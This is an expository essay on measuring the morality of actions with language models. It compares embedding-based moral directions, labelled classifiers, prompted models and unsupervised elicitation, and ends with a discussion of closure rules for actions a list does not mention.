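Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, developed this into a method for scoring any phrase. They chose 24 clearly positive verbs, such as "hug" and "thank", 24 clearly negative ones, such as "poison" and "bully", and 16 others, including "eat", "travel" and "lie". They put each verb into the ten questions from the Moral Choice Machine, converted the questions into vectors with a version of BERT adapted to whole sentences, and averaged the ten vectors. They then ran PCA on the 64 averages and called the first component the moral direction.

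A new phrase's score is its position along this direction. The researchers divide every score by the absolute value of the most extreme one, which belongs to "kill people", so that the results run from −1 to 1.

The first component explained 25.64% of the variance, which Schramowski and colleagues incorrectly call the majority. The component could still be useful as a moral score, because verbs differ in many ways unrelated to right and wrong. The second and third components had almost no correlation with people's moral judgements (0.03 and −0.01). With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first component explained only 12.11% of the variance and the second 7.86%, so no single direction stood out.

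To compare the scores with human judgements, the researchers asked 29 people in Darmstadt, described as students, to answer 117 questions such as "Should I steal money?" with yes or no. They then asked 234 people from ten countries the same questions on Mechanical Turk. Most of this second group came from Brazil, India, Britain and the United States, with only four people from Nigeria and one from Ethiopia. An action's human score is 1 if everyone answered yes and −1 if everyone answered no. The moral direction's scores correlated with the students' at 0.78 and with the online participants' at 0.79.

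These are strong correlations for a method that never saw a moral label for a phrase. But they leave room for large errors on particular actions:

| Action | Moral direction | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Having a gun | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
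| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

The direction scores eating meat almost the same as cannibalism, although the students were evenly split on meat and 90% of the online participants approved of it. It also ranks killing time above helping old people. Adding self-defence as a reason for having a gun made both groups more accepting, but it lowered the direction's score from −0.4 to −0.7.

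A human score of 0.1 for killing time means that about 55% of the online participants answered yes. The other 45% are unlikely to have considered killing time immoral. Many of them probably took "Should I kill time?" to ask whether it was a good idea. Talat and colleagues found the same ambiguity in "Should I do my homework?". Part of the agreement between the direction and the participants may therefore concern what is advisable rather than what is moral.

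### Morality or pleasantness

These errors may mean that embedding scores measure how pleasant a phrase sounds. "Have fun" and "brunch" score high, "suppurate" and "rot" score low, and adding complimentary words to a phrase about harming people raises its score. Pleasantness and morality go together often enough that a score based only on pleasantness would still match people's judgments of hugging and murder.

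Some results count against a simple version of this explanation. "Killing" scores −0.9 on the moral direction, but "killing time" scores 0.4, even though "time" is not a cheerful word. BERT must have learned something about how people use the whole phrase. The higher score could still reflect tone, because people tend to write about killing time in relaxed situations.

The moral direction has also had a practical success, which is ambiguous in the same way. Schramowski and colleagues used it to stop GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, from producing abusive text. At each step, their program scored the text with each likely next word added and removed the words that took the score below a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the chance that at least one of several continuations of an abusive prompt would be toxic fell from 71% to 31%. The best competing method reduced it to 49%.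 But the automatic tool they used to measure toxicity largely detects rude and disrespectful wording, so a score for pleasantness should also do well at this task.

Researchers have sometimes treated agreement with pleasantness ratings as evidence that a moral score works. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) compares its scores for nearly 14,000 nouns with people's ratings of how pleasant the nouns are. It assumes that morally repulsive ideas should also feel unpleasant, which is reasonable on average, but a score that measured only pleasantness would do best on this test. A better test would use actions that are unpleasant but right, such as telling a patient bad news, and actions that are pleasantly worded but wrong, such as charming a widow out of her savings.

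Studies of newer models suggest a related problem, that their representation of approval is not limited to moral approval. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used pairs of acceptable and unacceptable statements, some about morality and some about other norms. It subtracted each model's average internal vector for the unacceptable statements from its average for the acceptable ones. Moral and other normative statements shared the resulting direction in all 14 models.

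The researchers found a separate direction for whether a subject is a moral one. When they added it to a model's internal vector and had the model complete a phrase ending in "is a matter of", moral words became 6 to 39 percentage points more likely. When they asked the model for a judgement instead, adding the direction lowered its evaluation of every kind of statement, and did not consistently lower it more for moral ones. These models therefore seem to represent whether a question is moral separately from whether something is acceptable. A score running from unacceptable to acceptable would mainly measure the second, so it could give a breach of etiquette and a betrayal the same mark.

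### One direction or several

Even within morality, a single line puts very different wrongs in the same place. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Cruelty to an animal and disloyalty to a friend would both score badly on the moral direction, but no one could tell from the score which concern each one violates.

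*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports a separate direction for each moral foundation inside a language model. In the layer where these directions are furthest apart, their average cosine similarity is about 0.22, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The foundations are therefore mostly distinct but have something in common. Methods that don't use labels mainly recover the common part, which seems to represent how morally significant a text is. This helps explain why PCA can produce a usable moral score but would be a poor way to identify what is wrong with an action.

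*Morality is Non-Binary* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from sentence embeddings. Its experiments separated the foundations successfully, but only after training on human labels. Researchers who want separate directions now often start from labelled examples. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), the direction for care, for instance, comes from comparing the average vector for scenarios labelled as care with the average for a contrasting set:

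d = mean(care scenarios) − mean(contrasting scenarios)

The calculation is as simple as PCA, but the labels determine what the direction represents. The researchers also compute a direction for ordinary social norms as a control, to help check whether a supposed moral direction reflects more than general rule-breaking.

### Other languages

If an embedding reflects its source texts, it could show how moral opinion differs between cultures. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues tested this for Arabic, Czech, English, German and Mandarin Chinese in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2023). They machine-translated the verbs and questions, then computed a moral direction for each language in both a model trained on that language and XLM-R, a model trained on many languages.

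The method failed at first for most of the models. When the researchers averaged a model's vectors for the words in a sentence, the correlation with the earlier online participants' answers was −0.13 for the English model and −0.30 for English in XLM-R. Both correlations rose to 0.86 after the researchers trained the models on pairs of sentences with labels such as whether one sentence contradicts the other. Finding the moral direction may therefore require no moral labels, but it relies on an embedding already improved with other kinds of labels.

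After this training, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across the five languages. This shows that the method works outside English, but not that each model reflects its own speakers' morality. The researchers compared every model with the opinions of the same 234 people, and the earlier study had collected no data specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers, so an Arabic model would have scored very well if it had reproduced the opinions of people in Brazil and Britain.

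To look for differences between languages, Hämmerl and colleagues scored film subtitles and their translations, then read the 500 pairs with the largest gaps in each comparison. Very large gaps were more often mistakes than cultural differences:

| German | English | German score (XLM-R) | English score (XLM-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pures Gift. | Pure poison. | 0.65 | −0.69 |
| Ich erwürg dich! | I'll strangle you! | 0.90 | −0.62 |
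| Verräter … wie Sie! | Traitors … like you! | −0.39 | 0.72 |

"Gift" is German for poison, and XLM-R probably treated it as the English word for a present. In "Traitors … like you!", the model seems to have treated "like you" as a sign of affection. The strangling example has no obvious explanation. These examples show how much the scores can depend on a single word, but not how common such errors are, because the researchers chose the pairs for their large gaps.

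The researchers also gave the models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists have used in many countries. They had to reword some statements because the models handled negation badly and gave very low scores to some statements with strongly negative words, including some that condemned something bad. Even after these changes, the models didn't reproduce the average human pattern of answers from any country. The models' answers differed between languages, but not in the ways that people in those countries differ. A developer therefore shouldn't expect a score requested in Czech to reflect Czech norms.

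### Older texts

Another way to compare moral opinion is to use texts from different periods. The 2020 version of *The Moral Choice Machine* further trained the Universal Sentence Encoder on one collection at a time, partly by having it predict the sentences before and after a given sentence. The collections ranged from 107,000 sentences of news from 1987 to 231 million sentences from nineteenth-century books. Another collection combined four religious texts, including the Bible and the Quran, with national constitutions.

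"Kill people" and "steal money" scored very badly in every collection. Marrying and becoming a good parent were among the most positive actions in news from 1987 and 1996–97, but ranked lower in news from 2008–09. Over the same years, going to work and going to school rose, and eating meat became less positive. In the scriptures and constitutions, going to church ranked eleventh, and trusting strangers was positive, though it was not in the books or the news.

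Some of these changes are plausible, but the method cannot show that they reflect changes in opinion. The researchers mark actions that never appear in a collection and report that the scores of such actions change anyway, so those changes cannot come from anything the texts' writers wrote about the actions. The encoder had also learned from modern text before the extra training, and presumably kept some of what it learned. Combining scriptures with constitutions makes it impossible to tell whether the Bible or a constitution is responsible for the score of trusting strangers.

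Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, address some of these problems in a 2026 study of how more than 20,000 concepts gained or lost moral significance over 150 years. They start from an experiment in which people see a word and give the first words that come to mind. For "smoking", common responses include "unhealthy", "addiction" and "bad". If a concept has T responses, of which M are moral words, P of them positive and N negative, its scores are

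moral relevance = M / T

moral polarity = (P − N) / 2T + ½

If 5 of a concept's 100 responses were positive moral words and 25 were negative, it would have a relevance of 0.30 and a polarity of 0.40, where 0.5 is neutral.

The experiment has no data from the 1850s, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict its scores from text. For each word, the network receives the average of BERT's embeddings of that word in a decade's texts, along with the words that most often appear beside it. They trained it on American texts from the 2000s, for which they had people's responses, then applied it to every decade back to the 1850s. Unlike the methods above, this one uses human data about particular words as training labels.

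The model's predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.67 for both relevance and polarity on words held back from training. It also did better than GPT-4o at ranking 117 concept categories by moral relevance, with a rank correlation of 0.74 against 0.57. These checks cover only the recent period, so for earlier decades Ramezani and colleagues tested whether the results fit what historians and psychologists would expect. Names of diseases had higher moral relevance than random words, and countries had slightly higher relevance and more negative polarity in wartime. The word "axis" rose sharply in the 1940s, because of the Axis powers, and again in the 2000s, possibly because of George W. Bush's phrase "axis of evil".

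The study also found that polarity partly overlaps with pleasantness. A word's polarity correlated at 0.445 with the emotional tone of the sentences in which it appears, so the two share about 20% of their variance. The finding about diseases still held when the researchers compared each disease with other words of similar tone.

Compared with earlier embedding studies, this is better evidence that a moral score can measure something besides tone, but it doesn't fully separate the two. The researchers took their moral words from a dictionary based on Moral Foundations Theory, then corrected it using pleasantness ratings. For example, they moved "war" from the positive words to the negative ones because people rate it as unpleasant, so pleasantness helped define the polarity scores the network learned to predict. The network also gives diseases a negative polarity, although having cholera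 isn't a moral failing. People associate cholera with harm, and in the dictionary, harm is a moral concern whether or not anyone is to blame.

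## Labelled training compared with embedding scores

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how pleasant an action's wording is and one for how much harm the action does. (A real embedding has hundreds, and few of them mean anything on their own.) The table gives invented vectors for eight actions and shows how three methods classify them.

| Action | Vector | Label | PCA | Class averages | Trained rule |
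|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help a friend | (0.8, 0.1) | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Kill time | (−0.4, 0) | permitted | forbidden (wrong) | permitted | permitted |
| Tell the truth | (0.5, 0.1) | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Eat bread | (0.2, 0) | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Kill people | (−0.8, 0.9) | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
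| Steal money | (−0.5, 0.7) | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Flatter a client to cheat them | (0.6, 0.8) | forbidden | permitted (wrong) | permitted (wrong) | forbidden |
| Poison a well | (−0.7, 0.8) | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores the labels, finds a direction of about (0.92, −0.40) that accounts for 81% of the variance. An action's score is therefore

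0.92 × pleasantness − 0.40 × harm

Pleasantness counts more than twice as much as harm because it varies more across these eight actions. The average score is −0.20. A developer who permits everything above the average will forbid killing time, which scores −0.37, and permit the flattery, which scores 0.23.

The simplest way to use the labels is to average the permitted vectors (0.275, 0.05) and the forbidden vectors (−0.35, 0.8), then take the direction from one average to the other. This gives harm slightly more weight than pleasantness. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, the method classifies killing time correctly but still permits the flattery, because its pleasant wording just outweighs its harm. Supervised training keeps adjusting the weights while errors remain, so it can reach a rule such as "forbid the action if harm exceeds 0.4", which classifies all eight actions correctly.

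PCA finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, which may not be the direction that separates permitted from forbidden actions. If the embedding had made every harm value three times as large, PCA's direction would have followed harm closely and separated all eight actions correctly, even though the actions themselves were the same. A developer needs some labelled actions to tell whether PCA's direction in a real embedding matches the labels.

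Labelled training can also pick up accidental patterns in the examples, a weakness that is hard to see in two dimensions. In an embedding of 768 numbers, very many rules would fit eight labels perfectly, and many of them would depend on accidents, such as the forbidden phrases being longer. PCA doesn't use the labels, so it can't overfit them. With very few labels, a direction found without them could therefore do better on new actions than a trained rule, and a developer can find out which to use only by testing both on real text.

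### The list behind an unlabelled score

PCA uses no labels, but someone has to choose the actions to analyse. To find the moral direction, Schramowski and colleagues chose 64 verbs, 48 of them because they were clearly good or clearly bad. To test how much the choice mattered, they repeated the analysis on three sets of 64 verbs drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English verbs.

For the random verb sets, the first component explained 14.73% of the variance on average, compared with 25.64% for the chosen verbs. Its correlation with people's answers was 0.78 for the chosen verbs, but fell to 0.64 and 0.60 for two of the random sets and to −0.01 for the third. The third set included "kill", "hit" and "suffer" among verbs like "roll", "import" and "register", and the largest difference among those verbs evidently had nothing to do with morality.

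The researchers then replaced their chosen verbs with different good and bad ones. The new direction correlated with the old one at 0.92, which suggests that the exact verbs matter little as long as someone picks them from the two extremes. This evidence is weaker than it seems because both selections drew on the dos and don'ts of the earlier word association study, so both directions could be biased towards pleasantness in the same way.

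Picking verbs from the extremes is a form of labelling, even if the labels never enter the calculation. People must also decide which end of the line is good and set a threshold. Schramowski and colleagues themselves call their method "few-shot", the usual term for methods that rely on a handful of examples. The choice is therefore between a method that uses a few dozen human judgements and one that uses many thousands.

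### Accuracy on everyday judgements

Schramowski and colleagues tested the moral direction on 966 pairs of statements from ETHICS. One pair contrasts shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person at the same distance. Another contrasts hiding during a game of hide and seek with hiding from a partner after cheating on her. The direction gave the acceptable statement the higher score in 84.16% of the pairs, without training on ETHICS.

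That looks close to the 86.5% that fine-tuned BERT-base scored on the same list, but BERT had to judge each statement separately. Choosing the better of two is easier because it needs no threshold. Suppose the scores of acceptable and unacceptable statements follow bell curves of equal width σ, with averages a distance D apart, and let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Then

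accuracy on pairs = Φ(D / √2σ)

accuracy on single statements = Φ(D / 2σ)

An accuracy of 84.16% on pairs implies that D is about 1.42σ, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 76% on single statements. By the same calculation, BERT-base's 86.5% on single statements corresponds to about 94% on pairs. The real gap may be larger, because the two statements in a pair share most of their words, so many of the errors in their scores cancel out when the method compares them.

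Prompting offers another way to avoid training on a list. The developer simply asks a language model for its verdict, which is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no examples. Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi with prompted models on the Norm Bank:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Delphi, trained on the Norm Bank | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 60.2% |
| GPT-3, with examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
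| GPT-3.5, no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 79.5% |

They conclude that general training does not give language models the full ability to predict people's moral judgements. But a handful of examples closed more than two-thirds of the gap between GPT-3 and Delphi. So few examples can hardly have taught GPT-3 much about morality. They more likely taught it the Norm Bank's conventions, such as where "it's okay" ends and "it's good" begins. GPT-4 had no examples to learn these conventions from, so its score probably understates how well it can predict people's moral judgements.

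These models are old, and newer ones do well on similar tests. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of ETHICS, reports that GPT-4o answered more than 90% of commonsense items correctly with eight examples in the prompt. A Japanese model with 13 billion weights reached 89%. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tests open models in six languages. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.87 in English on two ETHICS tasks (1 is perfect). In Hindi it scored 0.93 on one task and 0.13 on the other. The lower score is far worse than guessing, so it probably comes from a problem with the answer format or the translation rather than a different moral outlook.

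### Getting a model to label its own list

A developer can also have a model label the whole list and then train on the model's labels. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, did this with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for the set of labels that makes this total as large as possible:

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other actions and their labels) − a penalty for contradictions

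Here xᵢ is an action and yᵢ is its proposed label. A label adds more to the total if the model can predict it more easily from all the other labels. The penalty applies to contradictions, such as "A is better than B" together with "B is better than A". The algorithm starts with a few random labels, proposes new labels or changes to old ones, and usually keeps a change only if the total rises.

With PCA, a person has to specify which end of the axis is good. ICM doesn't need this step because its labels are the words "True" and "False", applied to claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and the model has already learned what those words mean.

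Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to four open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. On 2,024 yes-or-no entries from the Norm Bank, its labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time for every model, which was better than prompting the same models or their chatbot versions. In three of the four cases, fine-tuning on ICM's labels did slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels. On ETHICS, fine-tuning on human labels did better than ICM alone, and fine-tuning on ICM's labels closed that gap on most tasks. The gains varied a great deal between tasks:

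| ETHICS task | Model | Base model, prompted | With ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Which event is more pleasant | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Which event is more pleasant | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| Which event is more pleasant | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |

On the pleasantness task, the two smaller models did much worse than RoBERTa-large, an older and far smaller model that ranked about 80% of such pairs correctly after training on human rankings. ICM can bring out only distinctions that a model already represents clearly, and small differences in how pleasant two afternoons were may not be among them.

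The result on the Norm Bank is impressive, but it doesn't make large lists unnecessary. The human labels that ICM matched came from a sample of about 2,000 entries. Delphi used 1.7 million, and a version trained on fewer than 1,700 was 86.9% accurate. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough. ETHICS and the Norm Bank had also been public for years before developers trained some of these models. If the training text included parts of either list, ICM may have recovered human labels that the models had already seen.

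### Identifying the moral concern

Researchers have made the most direct comparisons on the related task of detecting which of the five moral foundations, such as care or loyalty, a text involves. Classifiers for this task don't separate right from wrong, since "respect your elders" and "ignore your elders" both involve authority. But both tasks involve the same choice between labels, embeddings and prompts.

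Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, tested several methods on the same tweets, Reddit comments and news sentences. They measured AUC, the probability that a method scores a random text that involves a given moral foundation higher than a random text that doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC across the five foundations |
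|---|---|
| Similarity to the average embedding of some seed words | 0.51–0.59 |
| Logistic regression on fixed sentence embeddings | 0.76–0.81 |
| Mformer, a fine-tuned RoBERTa for each foundation | 0.83–0.85 |

Embedding similarity was barely better than guessing, and even counting words from a moral dictionary did better. Labels explain only part of logistic regression's advantage over embedding similarity, because logistic regression also used a better embedding of the whole sentence, while the similarity method averaged older word embeddings. Logistic regression and Mformer are easier to compare, as both use labels and versions of RoBERTa. The difference between them suggests that fine-tuning the language model adds about 0.06 to the score, much less than the other improvements together.

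*Morality is Non-Binary* isolates the effect of labels better because it trains the same sentence embedding further on the same tweets, once with labels and once without. Training with labels pulls together tweets that share a label, such as "betrayal", and pushes other tweets away. Training without labels makes two slightly different vectors for each tweet by randomly switching off parts of the network, then pulls those two together and pushes random tweets away.

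The researchers then sorted the words of a moral dictionary into ten clusters by their embeddings and measured the share of words with the most common label in their cluster. The original embedding scored 0.56. Training with labels raised this to 0.71, but training without labels lowered it to 0.45. The unlabelled training separated every tweet from every other, so nothing in it kept two tweets about betrayal close together. More relevant text therefore did not replace the labels. The original embedding formed its clearest clusters when the researchers set the number of clusters to two, which is consistent with a single scale from good to bad.

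### Familiar and unfamiliar text

A classifier trained on tweets about protests may learn that certain hashtags go with fairness, which is useless for judging a family argument. A prompted model hasn't learned such shortcuts from the list, so it should lose less accuracy on a different kind of text.

Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand Morality?*, tested this on Reddit comments about three topics. They trained a RoBERTa-large classifier on each topic and tried it on the other two, then compared it with GPT-3 without examples. These are the F1 scores:

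| Test topic | GPT-3, prompted | RoBERTa, trained on one of the other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 0.66 | 0.71 and 0.75 |
| US politics | 0.59 | 0.65 and 0.68 |
| French politics | 0.69 | 0.65 and 0.75 |

The trained classifiers scored higher in five of the six comparisons. But most of the comments have no moral content, so these averages largely measure how well a method recognizes such comments. On rare foundations, a trained classifier could do worse. The one trained on US politics scored 0.06 for authority in French politics, compared with 0.21 for GPT-3.

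GPT-3 was also not much better than a far smaller model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. Bulla and colleagues used this model to test whether "This text conveys the moral values of care" followed from a comment. It came within 0.04 of GPT-3 on every topic. In *Large Language Models meet moral values*, Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues (2025) ranked six later language models on the same collection of comments. All six beat the smaller model, and GPT-4 came first.

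Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, compared several newer models with a fine-tuned DeBERTa, which they trained either on the site it would face in the test or on a different one. Averaging their F1 scores over the five foundations gives the following:

| Test texts | DeBERTa, trained on the same site | DeBERTa, trained on the other site | Claude Sonnet 4, prompted |
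|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Twitter | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Skórski and Landowska conclude that fine-tuning remains superior, but DeBERTa's lead shrinks by around 70% when it is tested on a site it wasn't trained on. On fairness in tweets, Claude scored higher than DeBERTa, 0.67 to 0.63.

The test also favours DeBERTa in two ways. A prompted model outputs yes or no, whereas DeBERTa outputs a probability, so the researchers can choose its threshold. They also seem to have chosen a different threshold for each measure. For authority on Reddit, they report that DeBERTa missed 13.7% of the cases but found only 63.8% of them, which can't both be true at one threshold.

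The labels matter more, because a text counted as involving a foundation if any one annotator had marked it. A model that reads texts as most annotators do would miss many of these cases, and the prompted models often missed more than 58% of them. DeBERTa could learn the one-annotator rule from its training labels. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) uses more than 250,000 annotations and treats disagreements between annotators as uncertainty about the right label. It finds that language models do about as well as the best annotators, missing fewer cases but raising slightly more false alarms. So the way annotators' labels are combined can reverse the assessment of a model.

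The widest comparison is in *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026). It includes MoVa, which prompts a large language model about all the foundations together, and Fu and Rizoiu's own classifier, CHARM. Mformer was trained on the first three collections below, and CHARM on the first four. The scores are AUCs.

| Collection | Mformer | MoVa, prompted | CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
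| Reddit comments | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| News | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Tweets in four languages | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Debate arguments | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Rules from Social Chemistry 101 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Rules about chatbots' replies | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Psychologists' short scenarios | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Mformer scores higher than MoVa on all three collections it was trained on and lower on the other six. Two of the six contain text in other languages, which puts a classifier built from an English model at a disadvantage, but Mformer also scores lower on the four that are in English. MoVa's 0.96 may be slightly inflated, because psychologists published the scenarios used for that score in 2015 and the language model's training data could have included them.

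CHARM roughly matches MoVa on unfamiliar text, so training on labels doesn't necessarily cause poor transfer. Its training includes the words annotators highlighted as reasons for their labels, and it receives scores from a dictionary of seven kinds of cooperation, such as loyalty to a group and respect for property. Without the cooperation scores, CHARM's F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.50 on the psychologists' scenarios. CHARM builds on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights, so some of its advantage over Mformer may come from a better base model.

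### Probes with and without labels

A linear probe, like the one Anthropic runs on Claude's activations, needs labelled examples. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* cites an earlier finding that such probes can tell moral from neutral text using only the first layer of OLMo-2, an open model. They also come close to their best accuracy early in the model's training.

The probe's success at the first layer may come from detecting moral vocabulary, since that layer has had little chance to combine words. High accuracy shows only that the probe's input contains something that correlates with the labels, which the model itself may not use. The same research therefore adds random noise to the model's internal numbers and measures how much the probe can tolerate. By this measure, the representation of moral content keeps developing long after the probe's accuracy has levelled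 off.

Contrast-consistent search, an unlabelled alternative from 2022, uses logic in place of verdicts. It presents each claim in two versions, one marked true and one marked false, and looks for a probe whose two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ make this loss small:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. For "stealing is wrong", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

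Many properties other than truth satisfy these conditions. A probe that called every claim about money true and every other claim false would have a loss of zero. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the method improves only modestly on zero-shot prompting and performs much worse than supervised methods. ICM's requirement that the labels predict one another is meant to rule out such accidental solutions, though labels that divided claims by subject would also be fairly predictable.

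Sparse autoencoders, another unlabelled tool, are networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found that some of these features had clear links to particular moral foundations. Interpreting the features still required labels, since showing that one represents loyalty means comparing it with texts that people consider to be about loyalty. The study also found that the models' representation of the foundations forms during training on ordinary text, and that later training to turn a model into an assistant changes parts of it. A direction that works on a base model may therefore need checking again on the chatbot made from it.

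### Cost

Labels are expensive to collect. The tweets in Mformer's training data have at least three annotations each, which makes more than 100,000 judgements, but the trained classifier can run on an ordinary computer. A prompted model costs nothing to prepare, but its provider charges for every text. Skórski and Landowska report that in May 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 cost $3 per million input tokens and GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15. At 300 tokens for each comment and its instructions, the input for a million comments would have cost $900 with Claude Sonnet 4 or $45 with GPT-4o-mini. ICM uses computation instead of annotators, but it needs so much that Alizadeh and colleagues limited their Norm Bank test to 2,024 entries.

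The moral direction takes the least effort to set up and run, but it saves less than it seems to, because a developer still needs labelled actions to set the threshold and to test whether the direction works at all. The developer could use a few hundred of those labels to train a logistic regression on the same embeddings, then keep whichever method did better on the remaining labels. I expect the moral direction would rarely do better.

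### Correcting a mistake

A developer who notices that the PCA score in the eight-action example permits the flattery might add three similar frauds to the list: (0.7, 0.9), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.7). Without labels, this makes the problem worse. PCA's direction moves from (0.92, −0.40) to about (0.99, −0.16), so harm gets even less weight. The new actions are harmful but pleasantly worded, so they weaken the correlation between harm and unpleasant wording that gave harm its weight.

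When the same three actions are added with labels, the average of the forbidden actions moves to about (0.06, 0.8), the direction between the averages depends mostly on harm, and the method gets all eleven actions right. A correction to a trained classifier can still spread too far, because a new label also affects other actions with similar vectors. A prompted model is the easiest to correct if the developer can put the mistake into words. For example, the developer could add "a pleasant manner does not excuse fraud" to the instructions, though the model may not apply this consistently.

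### Whose judgement the score captures

A list can come with a record of who labelled it, so users can object that the annotators of Social Chemistry 101 were mostly white Americans. The moral direction has no such record, so nobody can name the people whose opinions produced a score of −0.6 for eating meat. The researchers who chose the verbs also influenced that score, which is easy to overlook because they never labelled the phrase. Schramowski and colleagues say that BERT learned mainly from English books and Wikipedia and so may reflect English-speaking cultures of this century.

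Alizadeh and colleagues hope that eliciting a model's own judgements will avoid the prejudices of annotators. They repeated Delphi's test on statements about human rights and groups of people. When prompted, base models gave the wrong answer 11.97% of the time and their chatbot versions 9.85%. ICM lowered the error rate to 4.1%, but Delphi, which learned from crowdworkers' labels, had an error rate of 1.3% on the same set of rights and groups. Leaving out annotators also doesn't remove the prejudices in text from the web.

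Even when a model and a group of people give the same verdicts, their reasons may differ. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore asks both the annotators and the models to choose the moral principles behind each verdict, and compares their choices. It uses the annotators' majority verdict as a point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth". A trained classifier, an embedding score and a prompted model could all forbid flattering a client to cheat them, one because annotators condemned similar frauds, another because "cheat" is an unpleasant word. A developer who sees only the verdict would not know which to trust to catch a fraud described without that word.

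## How a classifier should judge actions the list does not mention

Some lists contain only forbidden actions or only permitted ones. A sign at a park gate forbids dogs, barbecues and ball games, and visitors assume they may read on the grass. A notice on a hospital's medicine cupboard names three nurses who may open it, and everyone else assumes they may not. In both cases people add a closure rule, which settles the status of whatever the list leaves out.

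A classifier can judge actions the list doesn't mention by one of two simple closure rules. Natural liberty permits everything the list doesn't forbid, and residual prohibition forbids everything the list doesn't permit. Any list a person can write leaves out nearly every possible action, so the closure rule can decide far more cases than the entries do. Suppose a company gives a software agent access to its files and a single prohibition, "delete backups". Under natural liberty, the agent is permitted to email the payroll to a stranger. If the company instead lists two permissions, "read files" and "copy files", and adds residual prohibition, the agent is forbidden to correct a spelling mistake.

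Someone has to work out which new actions the existing entries already cover before applying a closure rule. If a ban on killing people is read literally, natural liberty would permit poisoning a reservoir because the list does not mention it.

### What people infer from one-sided rules

Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, ran learning experiments to find out when people adopt each closure rule. People who learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, while people who learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition. This counts against the idea that moral thinking has a single fixed default, whether that default is to treat an action as allowed unless a rule forbids it or to look for a rule that allows it.

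The inference makes sense if people usually state the exceptions and leave the normal case unsaid. Suppose a newcomer thinks a place is equally likely to be permissive or strict. In permissive places, 90% of the rules that people bother to state are prohibitions, and in strict places only 20% are. After hearing one prohibition, the newcomer should put the probability that the place is permissive at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. After two, it should be about 95%. (These figures are invented.)

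The experiments test what learners conclude about unlisted actions, not whether those conclusions are correct. An action may be missing from a list of prohibitions because the writer ran out of time or never imagined it, not because it is allowed. Still, a developer who publishes such a list should expect readers to treat everything else as allowed.

### Fitting a classifier to prohibitions alone

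A classifier trained only on prohibitions forbids everything. Every label is "forbidden", so each training step raises the bias, the constant that the classifier adds to every action's score. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives every action, including reading on the grass, a probability of 1 of being forbidden.

The developer therefore has to assume something about the actions that aren't on the list. One option is to collect many ordinary actions from text and label them all "permitted", which builds natural liberty into the training. But some of them will be wrongs that the list's writers forgot, and the classifier will learn to permit those and similar actions.

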